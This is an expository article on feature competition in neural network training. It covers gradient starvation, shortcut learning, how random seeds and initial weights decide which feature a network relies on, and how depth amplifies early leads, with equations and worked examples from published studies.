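# Feature competition, gradient starvation and symmetry breaking in neural network training

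## Features, seeds and what it means for features to compete

Feature competition occurs when several properties of the training data predict the same answer and a neural network learns to rely on some of them and neglect the rest. This matters because properties that occur together in the training data can occur separately in later data. Two networks with equally good training scores may then give different answers to the same new input, depending on which property each one relies on. Researchers want to know what causes this uneven reliance and how much it depends on chance, that is, whether a second training run with different random numbers would produce a network that relies on the same property.

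Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) give a clear example in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They took a public dataset with 12,500 photographs each of cats and dogs and rescaled the pixels so that every pixel in a cat picture lay between 0 and 127, the dark half of the usual scale, and every pixel in a dog picture between 128 and 255. They then trained a standard image network to tell the two animals apart. The network correctly classified 100% of the altered pictures held back for testing but only 43.2% of untouched photographs, a little worse than guessing.

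Rescaling roughly halves the contrast of a picture but leaves whiskers, ears and outlines in place, so shape still separated cats from dogs in the training data. Brightness separated them far more simply, since after the rescaling the value of any single pixel gives the answer. Tachet des Combes and colleagues concluded that the network had learned brightness and used nothing else. They report one accuracy figure and do not say how many runs it came from, so readers cannot tell how much the result would vary between runs. The experiment also measures only what the network's answers depend on, and the inner layers may have kept some information about shape that did not reach the output.

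### Strength and availability

A feature is a property of the input that a network can compute and use to predict the target (here, the label "cat" or "dog"). *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) formally defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a real number, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. The feature's usefulness is the average, over the data, of that number multiplied by the label, with the two labels written as +1 and −1.

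Dogs are labelled +1 and cats −1. A brightness detector that outputs +1 for a bright picture and −1 for a dark one has the maximum usefulness, 1, on the altered photographs. A shape detector that is right 90% of the time for each animal has a usefulness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. On untouched photographs, the shape detector's usefulness would still be 0.8, but the brightness detector's would drop to about zero, assuming people photograph cats and dogs in similar light.

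Predictive strength, written *s*, is how closely a feature's signal is tied to the target in the training data. In a model with only two features, *s* is the size of that signal. Availability is how easily a given architecture extracts the feature, regardless of how well it predicts the target. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied the two separately in artificial datasets generated from two hidden numbers. The share of examples in which a number's sign matched the label determined how well it predicted the label. They changed availability either by amplifying a number's contribution to the input or by passing it through layers of random nonlinear functions, which a network would have to undo.

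A network can rely on a more available feature over a more predictive one. In one experiment in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), a small network relied on an easily decoded feature with a predictivity of 0.8, even though the data also contained a harder-to-decode feature with a predictivity of 0.9.

Not everyone uses "strength" to mean predictivity alone. *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a mainly theoretical paper, computes a feature's strength from both the labels and how the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. Hermann and colleagues object that this combines predictivity with availability, so a feature can score high either because it predicts well or because the network responds to it readily. Availability is harder to measure by itself in real data, where nobody built the features in. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes checking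 how closely a candidate label matches the patterns that a given network learns fastest.

### Logits, loss and coupled equations

A network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Given a photograph, the cat-and-dog network computes a single number, the logit, which is positive for "dog" and negative for "cat". The more confident the answer, the further the logit is from zero. A fixed S-shaped function, the sigmoid, converts a logit *u* into the probability of "dog", 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)). A logit of 0 gives 50%, and a logit of 4 gives about 98%.

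The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right label. For a dog picture, the loss is 0.69 at a logit of 0 and 0.018 at a logit of 4. Gradient descent lowers this loss in small steps. Each step computes which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, then moves the weight slightly in that direction. In practice, each step uses a minibatch, a small random batch of photographs, instead of all of them.

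With this loss, the push that a dog picture gives to its logit equals one minus the probability the network assigns to the right label. The push is 0.5 when that probability is 50% and 0.02 when it is 98%, regardless of how the network reached it. If brightness alone has brought the dog pictures to 98%, the weights that respond to ears and muzzles are also trained with a push of only 0.02.

"Competition" is shorthand for this kind of dependence. Features have no aims. What exists is a set of coupled equations, in which the growth rate of one feature's weight contains the weight of another. Tachet des Combes and colleagues write out such equations for a simplified network and a class of examples that all contain one common feature, while only a fraction λ of them also contain a rarer one. Let α and β stand for the network's response to the common and the rare feature, and *z* for the output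 weight that both pass through. The response to the rare feature then grows at the rate

β′ = λ*z* / (1 + e^(*z*(α + β))).

The factor 1/(1 + e^(…)) is the same "one minus the probability" as before. For a given *z*, a larger α makes this factor smaller, so β grows more slowly. Researchers call this loss of training signal gradient starvation.

### What a seed fixes

Training involves random choices, which a computer draws from a generator whose starting point is a number called the seed. Changing the seed changes all the choices it controls. The two that matter most are the initial weights and the data order. The initial weights are small random values, so before training some units happen to respond weakly to brightness and others to part of an ear. The data order determines which photographs share a minibatch and which come early.

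Earlier work on fine-tuning language models generally used one seed to set both the initial weights and the order of the training data. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) used a separate seed for each. They took BERT, an already trained language model, and trained it further on four language tasks, combining every one of 25 sets of initial weights with every one of 25 data orders on the three smaller tasks, and 15 with 15 on the largest. Initial weights and data order contributed about equally to the spread in scores. This is surprising because only 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights, those in the new output layer, started at random.

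Which sources of randomness a seed controls also depends on the code. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout (the random switching-off of units during training), but the code didn't pass it to the routine that shuffles the data. All runs in a group therefore saw the examples in the same order, so the spread between them doesn't include the effect of varying that order.

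*The FID Lottery* (2026) studies generative models whose training also adds fresh random noise, and it varies one source of randomness at a time. The noise produced the largest spread in quality scores between runs (a standard deviation of 0.336), ahead of initial weights (0.294) and data order (0.221). Varying all three at once gave 0.438, less than they would give if they acted independently. With all three fixed, tiny rounding differences remained because several processors do not always add numbers in the same order, but those differences did not drive the spread. It is therefore close to true that the same seed gives the same network, provided the seed controls all the random draws.

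### Lazy and rich training

What a network can learn depends heavily on how far its weights move from their random initial values. In the lazy regime, they move so little that the network behaves as a linear model with fixed features. Any initial responses to brightness or ears stay roughly the same, and training only changes how much each one contributes to the logit. In the rich regime, the features themselves change, so a unit that responds faintly to ear-like edges can become an ear detector. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that very wide networks approach the lazy regime under standard scaling, and notes that networks in practice often operate far from it. Rich training can need far fewer examples than lazy training, particularly when the initial features suit the task badly.

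Small initial weights usually lead to rich training and large ones to lazy training. But *Get rich quick* (2024), which derives exact solutions for simple networks, finds that the relative size of the weights in different layers can move a network between these regimes even when all the weights are small. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) also treats relative scale as a separate cause.

This distinction limits what the proofs cover. The central theorem of *Gradient Starvation* assumes the lazy regime, in which the features and their strengths are fixed from the start. The equation for β comes from a network with one hidden layer whose weights do change, but its derivation requires strong assumptions about the data and the initial weights. The network that classified cats and dogs was much deeper and met neither set of conditions, so the theorems offer an explanation of its behaviour but don't prove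 that it had to behave that way.

### Suppression, preference and chance

Inductive bias is the preference for some solutions over others that fit the same data. It comes from the architecture, the initialization scheme, the loss and the optimizer (the exact rule for taking steps), so it stays the same from one seed to the next. Two features are in a near-tie when they are so close in strength and availability that random differences between runs can decide which one the network adopts. Brightness and shape in the altered photographs seem far from a near-tie, because any one pixel gives the answer and it is hard to imagine a seed that would have led the network to whiskers.

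It helps to keep three questions apart:

- Why does learning one feature hold back another?
- Which feature tends to win?
- Does the winner change from run to run?

These questions are easily confused but need separate answers. The shrinking gradient from well-classified examples explains why shape got so little signal once the network had learned brightness. It does not explain why the network learned brightness first, because if shape had got ahead, the same effect would have held brightness back. The explanation for the head start has to come from strength, availability and inductive bias, including simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple features when complex ones predict as well or better. A tendency that holds on average over many runs may hold in every run or only in most of them.

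An experiment with strings of brackets shows that inductive bias and the seed both affect which rule a network learns. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) to accept or reject such strings. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. The rules give different answers for strings such as "())(", but the training data contained none of these. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings like those in the training data.

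On strings where the two rules give different answers, networks with one layer never followed the nesting rule, whatever their seed. Networks with two or three layers could follow either rule, depending on the seed and on settings such as weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The seed therefore affected which rule a network followed only in the deeper networks.

The networks also fell into distinct clusters, with few in between, which affects how researchers should report such results. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that researchers who average over seeds have already decided to treat the differences as noise. If half the networks count brackets and half check the nesting, the average describes a network that rarely occurs.

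How much the seed matters overall is harder to say, because it depends on what is measured. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, varying only the initial weights and the data order. The final training losses all lay within a 5% band. After fine-tuning on a new geometric task, accuracy on combinations of cities not seen in fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. When Yang and Park crossed the initial weights of ten runs with their data orders, success depended on the particular combination rather than on either factor alone.

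That setting is small and synthetic, and larger models can look much more consistent across runs. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares 160-million-parameter language models that differ only in initial weights or only in data order. The broad pattern of which kinds of text contributed most at each stage of training held up under both changes, though data order perhaps mattered slightly more. But this pattern sums over whole domains of text, so it could stay the same while two runs apply different rules to an unusual input.

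## Gradient starvation: how a learned feature removes the training signal for another

A training example's margin is its logit multiplied by its label (+1 or −1), so it is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. At margin *m*, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−*m*)). The gradient of this loss with respect to the logit has magnitude 1/(1 + e^*m*), which is one minus the probability the network assigns to the correct label. This magnitude falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.12 at 2 and 0.0067 at 5, whichever feature produced the margin.

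### A common feature and a rare one

From their equations for a common and a rare feature, Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved a limit on how much a network learns about the rare one. Call the common one feature 1 and the rare one feature 2, and let *q* (λ in the paper) be the fraction of the class that contains feature 2. Neither feature appears in the other class, so feature 2 is a perfect sign of the class wherever it occurs. The responses α and β to features 1 and 2, and the output weight *z* that they share, are coupled as follows:

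α′ = *qz* / (1 + e^(*z*(α + β))) + (1 − *q*)*z* / (1 + e^(*z*α))

β′ = *qz* / (1 + e^(*z*(α + β))).

The first term in α′ comes from examples with both features, and the second from examples with feature 1 only. The features have equal magnitude in these equations and differ only in how often they occur.

The proof uses the fact that β is positive and can only grow. A positive β makes *z*(α + β) larger than *z*α, so an example with both features increases α no faster than an example with feature 1 alone. Replacing the faster rate with the slower one in α′ gives α′ ≥ *z*/(1 + e^(*z*(α + β))), and the right-hand side equals β′/*q*. The response to feature 1 therefore grows at least 1/*q* times as fast as the response to feature 2. If it also starts at least 1/*q* times as large, β never exceeds *q*α.

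Training stops once every example of the class gets a probability of at least 1 − *d*. The last examples to reach this level are those with only feature 1, so at that moment *z*α = log((1 − *d*)/*d*). An input with only feature 2 has the logit *z*β, which is at most *q* times as large. The network's confidence in that input is therefore at most

1 / (1 + exp(−*q* log((1 − *d*)/*d*))).

For *q* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.0001, the logarithm is 9.21, a tenth of it is 0.92, and the bound is about 72%. The network's confidence is 99.99% on an example with only feature 1 and at most about 72% on one with only feature 2, although each feature predicts the label perfectly.

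Rarity alone would not produce such a gap. Suppose that *z* stays at 1, both responses start at zero, and feature 2 trains on the same tenth of the examples, with feature 1 removed from them. In the time feature 1 needs to reach 99.99%, feature 2 would reach about 99.9%. Most of the gap comes from the training signal that feature 1 has already removed.

The theorem needs strong assumptions: examples of the same class must point in broadly similar directions, examples of opposite classes must not, and each hidden unit must respond to only one class from the start. Tachet des Combes and colleagues concede that giving feature 1 a head start is partly unfair. They also prove a version without the head start, where the bound has an extra term that depends on the initial responses and is small when the initial weights are small. The bound also depends on when training stops. It is 61% at *d* =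 0.01 and rises towards 100% as *d* shrinks towards zero.

### Starvation in a linearized network

The theory in *Gradient Starvation* covers networks of any depth, but only in the lazy regime, where the outputs are a linear function of the weights θ. It uses the matrix of the outputs' derivatives with respect to the weights, which has one row per training example and one column per weight, and multiplies each row by the example's label. Singular value decomposition factors the resulting matrix into *USV*ᵀ. The columns of *V* are perpendicular directions in weight space, which the paper calls features. For each feature, the matching number *s*ⱼ in *S* is its strength, and the matching column of *U* lists how much it counts in each example. The network's response to the feature, *r*ⱼ, is the sum of all the margins weighted by that column of *U*.

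Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 reduces the response to feature 2 at the end of training. In symbols, dr₂*/d(s₁²) < 0, where the star marks the value at the optimum. The loss is cross-entropy plus weight decay, (λ/2)‖θ‖², where λ is now the penalty strength.

The coupling becomes visible in the dual equations, whose unknowns are the pushes from the examples instead of the weights. Let *a*ᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(*m*ᵢ)) be the push from example *i*. At the optimum, weight decay exactly balances the pushes, which gives one equation per example:

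log((1 − *a*ᵢ)/*a*ᵢ) = (1/λ) Σⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ*a*ⱼ, with *K* = *US*²*U*ᵀ.

The left-hand side is the margin of example *i*. On the right, *K*ᵢⱼ measures how strongly training on example *j* affects the margin of example *i*. If *K* were diagonal, each example's margin would be independent of the other examples.

Theorem 2 of the paper covers a case with two examples and two features. Feature 1 contributes mainly to example 1 but also adds a small amount δ to example 2. The entry of *K* that links the examples is then δ√(1 − δ²)(*s*₁² − *s*₂²), which is zero if δ is zero or the feature strengths *s*₁ and *s*₂ are equal. When feature 1 is stronger, the theorem shows that d*r*₂*/d(*s*₁²) is negative. Strengthening feature 1 also raises the margin of example 2, which reduces the training signal for feature 2. If δ were negative, so that feature 1 counted slightly against example 2, the same formula would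 give the opposite result.

A negative derivative means only that the response to feature 2 shrinks, possibly by very little. To first order, the effect is proportional to δ. The proof also assumes that δ is small and that weight decay is small compared with the squared strengths. In a numerical check with a larger overlap (δ = 0.6) and *s*₂ fixed at 2, the response to feature 2 still fell as *s*₁ rose from 2 to 6.

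### A penalty on the logits

Spectral decoupling, the remedy that *Gradient Starvation* proposes, replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the logits *ŷ*, (λ/2)‖*ŷ*‖². In the linearized network, ‖*ŷ*‖² equals ‖*SV*ᵀθ‖², so the new penalty weighs each direction by the square of its strength and holds back strong features most. In the dual equations, this weighting puts a factor *S*⁻² next to *S*². The matrix *K* becomes *US*²*S*⁻²*U*ᵀ, which is the identity, and what remains is

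log((1 − *a*ᵢ)/*a*ᵢ) = *a*ᵢ/λ.

No other example appears in the equation for *a*ᵢ.

The same result follows without the dual. Labels are +1 or −1, so the square of a logit is the square of the margin, and the loss is a sum of separate terms log(1 + e^(−*m*)) + (λ/2)*m*². Each term is lowest at the margin where 1/(1 + e^*m*) = λ*m*. For λ = 0.01 that margin is about 3.4, or a confidence of 97%. If the network can set the output for each training example independently, every example ends at this margin and the solution does not depend on the strengths. If it cannot, some strengths are zero, *S*⁻² does not exist, and the cancellation fails.

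*Gradient Starvation* also gives an informal reason to expect the penalty to help. A network can lower the loss on a poorly classified example by relying more on a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. Relying more on the old feature also enlarges the logits of examples the network already classifies correctly, which increases the penalty.

### Experiments with the penalty

The experiments used ordinary networks in the rich regime, which the theorem does not cover. In the simplest experiment, two crescent-shaped groups of points in a plane lie so close together that only a curved boundary can separate them. Shifting the groups slightly apart leaves a gap of 0.1, so a straight line can also separate them. A network with 500 hidden units then learned an almost straight boundary very close to the points. Weight decay, dropout, batch normalization (a rescaling of the signals inside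 the network) and a different optimizer did not change this, but the logit penalty produced a curved boundary with more room on both sides. The published boundaries are averages over ten runs, so they do not show how much individual runs differed.

In Colored MNIST, a network has to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Each digit is red or green, and its colour matches the label in 90% of one training set, 80% of the other and only 10% of the test set. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Averaged over ten runs, the network scored 23.7% on the test set with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty.

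The penalized network had still learned colour. On blank coloured images both networks scored 9.4%, but only the ordinary one predicted with high confidence. Shape could therefore outweigh colour in the penalized network when a digit was present.

Colored MNIST is nevertheless a poor test of starvation. If the two training sets are equally large, colour predicts 85% of the training labels and shape 75%, so the best guess when they disagree is to follow colour. Even a perfect learner with no starvation would do this and fail on the test set. The penalized network got only 70.0% of the training labels right, less than colour alone would give, so the training data gives no reason to prefer it. *Gradient Starvation* therefore had to use the test set to choose the settings, as it did for every method in the comparison. In his online summary of the paper, the first author calls this "indeed cheating"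 and treats the results as a probe. The paper hints at a way around the problem, because the best time to switch on the penalty, step 450, was also when ordinary overfitting began.

CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is a cleaner case because the network predicts hair colour, which is visible in the picture. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images (1,387 of about 162,000), so a network can do well on average by associating blond hair with women. Accuracy on the worst-scoring group rose from 40.35% with ordinary training to 83.24% with the penalty. Group DRO, which requires each person's recorded gender during training, reached 87.78%.

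These figures come from a variant that pulls the logits towards a chosen value γ instead of zero, with λ and γ set separately for each class. *Gradient Starvation* reports choosing all four settings for the best worst-group accuracy, which requires knowing the groups when choosing them. One hair colour was also more than five times as common as the other, and separate settings per class can correct for that imbalance. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from undoing starvation. Average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. The paper notes that neglecting weak features can protect against overfitting when the dominant feature still predicts the label in new data.

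Gradient measurements give more direct evidence of starvation than accuracy does. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) tracked the size of the gradient reaching the image part of networks that combine several kinds of data about linked items. With one shared loss, that gradient rose briefly and then collapsed as the dominant kind of data reduced the remaining error. An additional loss kept the weaker part learning. In two other designs, the gradient shrank because shared layers weakened the signal. A small gradient therefore does not prove starvation without a comparison between designs like this one.

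It is uncertain whether methods that force a network to learn neglected features work at scale. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained groups of networks to differ from one another. Penalizing similar internal representations clearly helped in image classification. In language modelling, neither this method nor several alternatives beat a group of independently trained networks.

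### Slow or permanent?

The push 1/(1 + e^*m*) is never exactly zero, so a starved feature might catch up if training went on long enough. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied linear models trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy. They showed that when some linear rule classifies every training example correctly, the weights grow without limit, but from any starting point their direction approaches the maximum-margin solution. This is the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given size of the weights. The final direction therefore depends on the data and not on which feature was learned first, which is an objection to a purely dynamic account of starvation.

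Convergence is extremely slow. For almost all datasets, the remaining distance shrinks like 1/log *t* after *t* steps, so halving it requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion.

Even the maximum-margin solution may not use the starved feature. In the data of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, some examples contain only feature 1, so the weight on feature 1 has to give those examples a margin of 1 by itself. That weight also gives every other example a margin of 1, so the smallest weights that achieve this margin put nothing on feature 2. In a linear version of the model (*z* fixed at 1, *q* = 0.1), the response to feature 2 still grows without limit, but roughly as the logarithm of the response to feature 1. For the model to reach 99% confidence from feature 2 alone, the logit for feature 1 would have to be near 890. The number of steps needed for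 that has almost 400 digits, so the starvation is permanent in practice.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the limit itself can favour a worse predictor. In the paper's linear model, one input always equals the label. A second input is ten times larger but agrees with the label only 90% of the time, and the other 298 inputs are noise. After 50,000 passes through 1,000 examples, the model classified all the training data correctly but scored below 40% on test data in which the large input usually disagreed with the label.

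The model can get nine examples in ten right with a small weight on the large, unreliable input, and memorize the rest using the noise inputs. Puli and colleagues prove that, when the unreliable input is large enough and the exceptions are few enough, this combination needs smaller weights than any rule that relies more on the perfect input. Longer training moves the model towards this solution.

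Both results concern models with fixed features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network that learns its own features. The true label depends on whether two inputs differ, which no linear rule can express, but the training data also contain a linear shortcut. The paper shows that the shortcut competes with the true feature during training and eventually suppresses it.

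### Other losses, and what the penalty favours

Gradient starvation does not require cross-entropy. Suppose the linear version of the two-feature data is trained with the hinge loss instead, with both responses starting at zero. The hinge loss has a gradient of constant size until the margin reaches 1, and zero gradient after that. The two responses grow in the ratio 10 to 1 until they add up to 1. The examples with feature 2 then contribute no more gradient, and the response to feature 2 stays at 0.09. With squared error, which is smallest when every margin is exactly 1, the response to feature 2 first rises and then falls back to zero, because feature 1 alone fits every example. Cross-entropy is the only one of these three losses under which the response to feature 2 keeps growing.

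This seems to contradict *Gradient Starvation*, which conjectures that networks trained with squared error are more robust because they do not suffer from starvation. In a linearized network, squared error does give each singular direction its own equation, but these directions need not match what a person would call a feature. In the two-feature data, each direction mixes feature 1 with feature 2, so one of the original features can go unlearned even though the directions are independent.

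The same reasoning applies to the logit penalty, which gives every example the same best margin. In the linear model, the solution is therefore to reach that margin with feature 1 and put zero weight on feature 2. Spectral decoupling would thus not make the model learn the rare feature in the data that first illustrated starvation. It also would not guarantee that a network learns shape from the artificially darkened cats and brightened dogs, since brightness alone can bring every picture to the same margin.

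The penalty does favour a feature that works for all examples over one that fails on some. Puli and colleagues prove that, when there are more examples than inputs, a linear model with equal margins on all its training data uses only the input that works for every example. They built several losses that fall up to a chosen margin and rise beyond it, and the penalized cross-entropy loss has the same shape. These losses reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks. The losses also beat ordinary training when neither the training data nor the validation data had labels for the shortcut, which removes the main doubt about the CelebA result.

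In *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) find that when the data follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a linear classifier trained with such a penalty learns weights that line up with Fisher's linear discriminant. This classical rule weighs a feature by how far it separates the classes relative to its spread within each class. Multiplying an input by ten does not change its influence under this rule, but can greatly increase its influence on a maximum-margin solution. The penalty can thus offset a difference in availability that comes only from scale. Beck and colleagues also found that the direction of the weights hardly depends on the penalty's strength. If this carried over to deep networks, tuning that strength carefully would matter less than the experiments in *Gradient Starvation* suggest.

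### Why starvation alone does not make the seed matter

In the linearized network, the loss with weight decay is convex and has exactly one minimum, because cross-entropy is convex in the outputs, the outputs are linear in the weights, and the term (λ/2)‖θ‖² curves upwards in every direction. Gradient descent with small enough steps reaches this minimum from any starting weights, so the same linear model always ends with the same responses to the same features, however badly one feature starves another. Without weight decay, the weights never settle at a finite point, but by the theorem of Soudry and colleagues they still approach the same direction from every starting point.

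The random seed can also affect the strengths of the features. The table of slopes that defines the features depends on the network's random initial weights, so two seeds give somewhat different strengths in a narrow network. These differences shrink as the network gets wider.

If two equally strong features occur in every training example, a linear model's weights for them receive the same gradient update at each step, whatever their current values. A weight that starts 0.01 ahead is still 0.01 ahead after a million steps, though both weights have grown far larger than that. The shrinking gradient slows both weights equally, so starvation does not widen the lead.

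Tachet des Combes and colleagues describe one case in which the initial values decide the outcome. A single hidden unit at first responds to an example from each class. Depending on its initial weights, it ends up responding to one class or the other, and a curve through the space of initial values separates the two outcomes. Unlike in the linear model, the unit's output weight also changes during training. This weight multiplies the growth of both responses, and the responses determine how the weight grows.

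## Why early leads grow in deep networks

In a linear model, a weight's size does not affect its gradient, but in a deep network it does, because each layer multiplies the signal by another weight. Two weights *a* and *b* in a row contribute the product *ab* to the output, so a small increase in *a* changes the output by that increase times *b*. While *b* is near zero, changing *a* hardly affects the loss, so gradient descent barely moves *a*. Once both weights have grown, the same error moves both faster. A feature with slightly larger weights therefore grows more with each training step than a feature with smaller ones.

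Early leads grow even in a network with no nonlinear operations. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), a theoretical study of feature learning, notes that adding hidden layers to a linear network dramatically changes its learning dynamics and makes its loss non-convex, although the network can still represent only linear functions. A single hidden layer therefore removes the guarantee that training reaches the same solution from any starting weights.

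### Two features at three depths

A small model, adapted from equations that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, shows how much depth matters. Every training example contains two features, with strengths *s*₁ and *s*₂, and the correct output is always 1. Each feature reaches the output through its own chain of *L* weights, which all start at the same value *a*ᵢ(0). The weights in a chain then get equal gradients and stay equal, so one number *a*ᵢ describes them all. The chain multiplies its feature by the pathway weight *u*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ^*L*.

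The residual, or remaining error, is *r* = 1 − *s*₁*u*₁ − *s*₂*u*₂, and the loss is *r*²/2. With very small training steps, each weight in chain *i* changes at the rate

d*a*ᵢ/d*t* = *s*ᵢ*r* *a*ᵢ^(*L*−1).

The pathway weight is a product of *L* such weights, so it changes at the rate

d*u*ᵢ/d*t* = *L* *s*ᵢ*r* *u*ᵢ^(2−2/*L*).

The exponent 2 − 2/*L* measures how strongly growth depends on current size. It is 0 for one layer, 1 for two and 4/3 for three, and it approaches 2 as the number of layers grows.

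Let *T* be the residual added up over training time. It is the same for both features because they share one residual. The solutions at the first three depths are:

- *L* = 1: *a*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ(0) + *s*ᵢ*T*
- *L* = 2: *a*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ(0) e^(*s*ᵢ*T*)
- *L* = 3: 1/*a*ᵢ(0) − 1/*a*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ*T*

Now suppose the features are equally strong (*s*₁ = *s*₂ = 1) and feature 1 starts 10% ahead, with *a*₁(0) = 0.011 and *a*₂(0) = 0.010. Training stops when *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 1.

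| Layers | What stays constant during training | Final *u*₁ | Final *u*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the difference *a*₁ − *a*₂ = 0.001 | 0.5005 | 0.4995 |
| 2 | the ratio *u*₁/*u*₂ = 1.21 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 3 | the difference 1/*a*₂ − 1/*a*₁ = 9.09 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

With three layers, 1/*a*₁ and 1/*a*₂ start at 90.9 and 100 and fall at the same speed. When *a*₁ reaches about 1, 1/*a*₂ is still about 10.1. By then, each of the three weights for feature 2 has grown about tenfold, to 0.099, but their product *u*₂ is only about 0.001, and the residual is gone. With four layers, *u*₂ would end near 3 × 10⁻⁷.

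At every depth, both features stop growing when the shared error disappears. Depth determines how much larger one feature has grown than the other by then, and therefore whether a small lead produces a winner-take-all outcome.

The constants in the table hold for any loss that gives both chains the same push, including cross-entropy, not just squared error. With three layers and cross-entropy, *a*₁ would grow without limit, but 1/*a*₂ could not fall below 9.09, so *u*₂ could not exceed 0.0013. In the linear models of gradient starvation, by contrast, the response to the starved feature kept growing, however slowly.

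The final split depends on the size of the initial weights as well as their ratio. If both chains in the three-layer model start fifty times larger, at 0.55 and 0.50, feature 1 has the same 10% lead, but the pathway weights end at 0.61 and 0.39. Smaller initial weights give the lead more time to grow before the error gets close to zero. With initial weights near 0.01, a 1% lead produces a final split of 0.88 to 0.12.

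Depth also amplifies differences in feature strength. If both chains in the two-layer model start at 0.01 but *s*₂ is 0.9 instead of 1, the pathway weights end at 0.73 and 0.30. With three layers and small initial weights, the feature with the larger product *s*ᵢ*a*ᵢ(0) ends up with nearly all the pathway weight. How often this is the stronger feature therefore depends on how widely the initial weights vary.

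### Exact learning curves

The two features in this model are redundant: once the network uses one of them fully, the other has no error left to correct. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli studied features that each explain a separate part of the target. They assumed uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and applied singular value decomposition to the correlations between inputs and outputs. This gives a set of modes, each of which pairs a pattern in the input with a pattern in the output. The strength *s* of a mode is the size of that correlation. If the initial weights line up with the modes, each mode develops independently and has its own residual, *s* − *u*. In a network with one hidden layer,

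τ d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*),

where τ is a time constant equal to one over the learning rate. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

*u*(*t*) = *s* e^(2*st*/τ) / (e^(2*st*/τ) − 1 + *s*/*u*(0)).

For *s* = 1 and a starting value of 0.0001, *u* takes 3.5τ to reach 0.1 but only another 2.2τ to reach 0.9. A mode half as strong gets halfway to its final value after 8.5τ, compared with 4.6τ for the stronger one. Learning time is roughly proportional to 1/*s*, so the network learns strong modes first. It still learns the weak modes, because learning a strong mode does not remove the error in the weak ones.

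Saxe and colleagues compared these curves with simulations that started from small random weights, where the modes do interact. They found that the curves were a reasonable approximation for both linear networks and a network with a tanh (S-shaped) nonlinearity, but warned that the agreement in the nonlinear case probably depends on the task.

Their equation for deeper networks has the same exponent, 2 − 2/*L*, as the two-feature model. Under this equation, the starting value matters more as depth increases. With one hidden layer and *s* = 1, starting at 0.0001 instead of 0.001 adds about 1.15τ to the delay before learning. In the limit of very many layers, the same change multiplies that delay by ten.

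### Plateaus between features

When a network learns modes at well-separated times, its loss falls in steps separated by long flat stretches, which occur near saddle points. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, as at a minimum, but the loss still falls in some directions. In a network with hidden layers, the point where all the weights are zero is a saddle, so a network with small initial weights starts near one. It leaves slowly, learns quickly, and may then slow down again near another saddle. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle learning.

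*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains where the later saddles come from. The theory covers layers made of interchangeable units, such as neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. The best solution for a network with one unit usually fits the data poorly, but the gradient there is zero. A network with 100 units can compute the same function, for example by leaving 99 of them at zero, and its gradient is then zero too. Training can therefore stall there until another unit starts to contribute. Zhang and colleagues call a solution simple if it needs few units, so in this theory a network moves from simpler solutions to more complex ones.

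How much the random seed matters depends on how a network leaves a saddle. In a two-layer linear network, the data set the order of learning, because all the units grow fastest along the strongest direction in the data. If the initial weights have size ε, then when the weights along the strongest direction (strength *s*₁) reach order 1, those along a weaker direction (strength *s*₂) are still only of order ε^(1 − *s*₂/*s*₁). For ε = 0.001, this is about 0.03 if the second direction is half as strong as the first, and 0.25 if it is 80% as strong. The network therefore learns two features closer together in time when their strengths are similar.

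In linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention layers in transformers, the heads instead become more unequal in size as they grow. The early dynamics resemble the equation d*v*/d*t* = *v*², whose solution has the same form as in the three-layer case above. The head with the largest initial weights reaches order 1 while the others are still of order ε.

Zhang and colleagues tested this difference in simulations. When they made all the directions in the data equally strong, the linear network lost every plateau except the initial one, but linear attention kept its plateaus. Adding heads to the attention model shortened the plateaus, because random initial values lie closer together when there are more of them. Adding units to the linear network had almost no effect.

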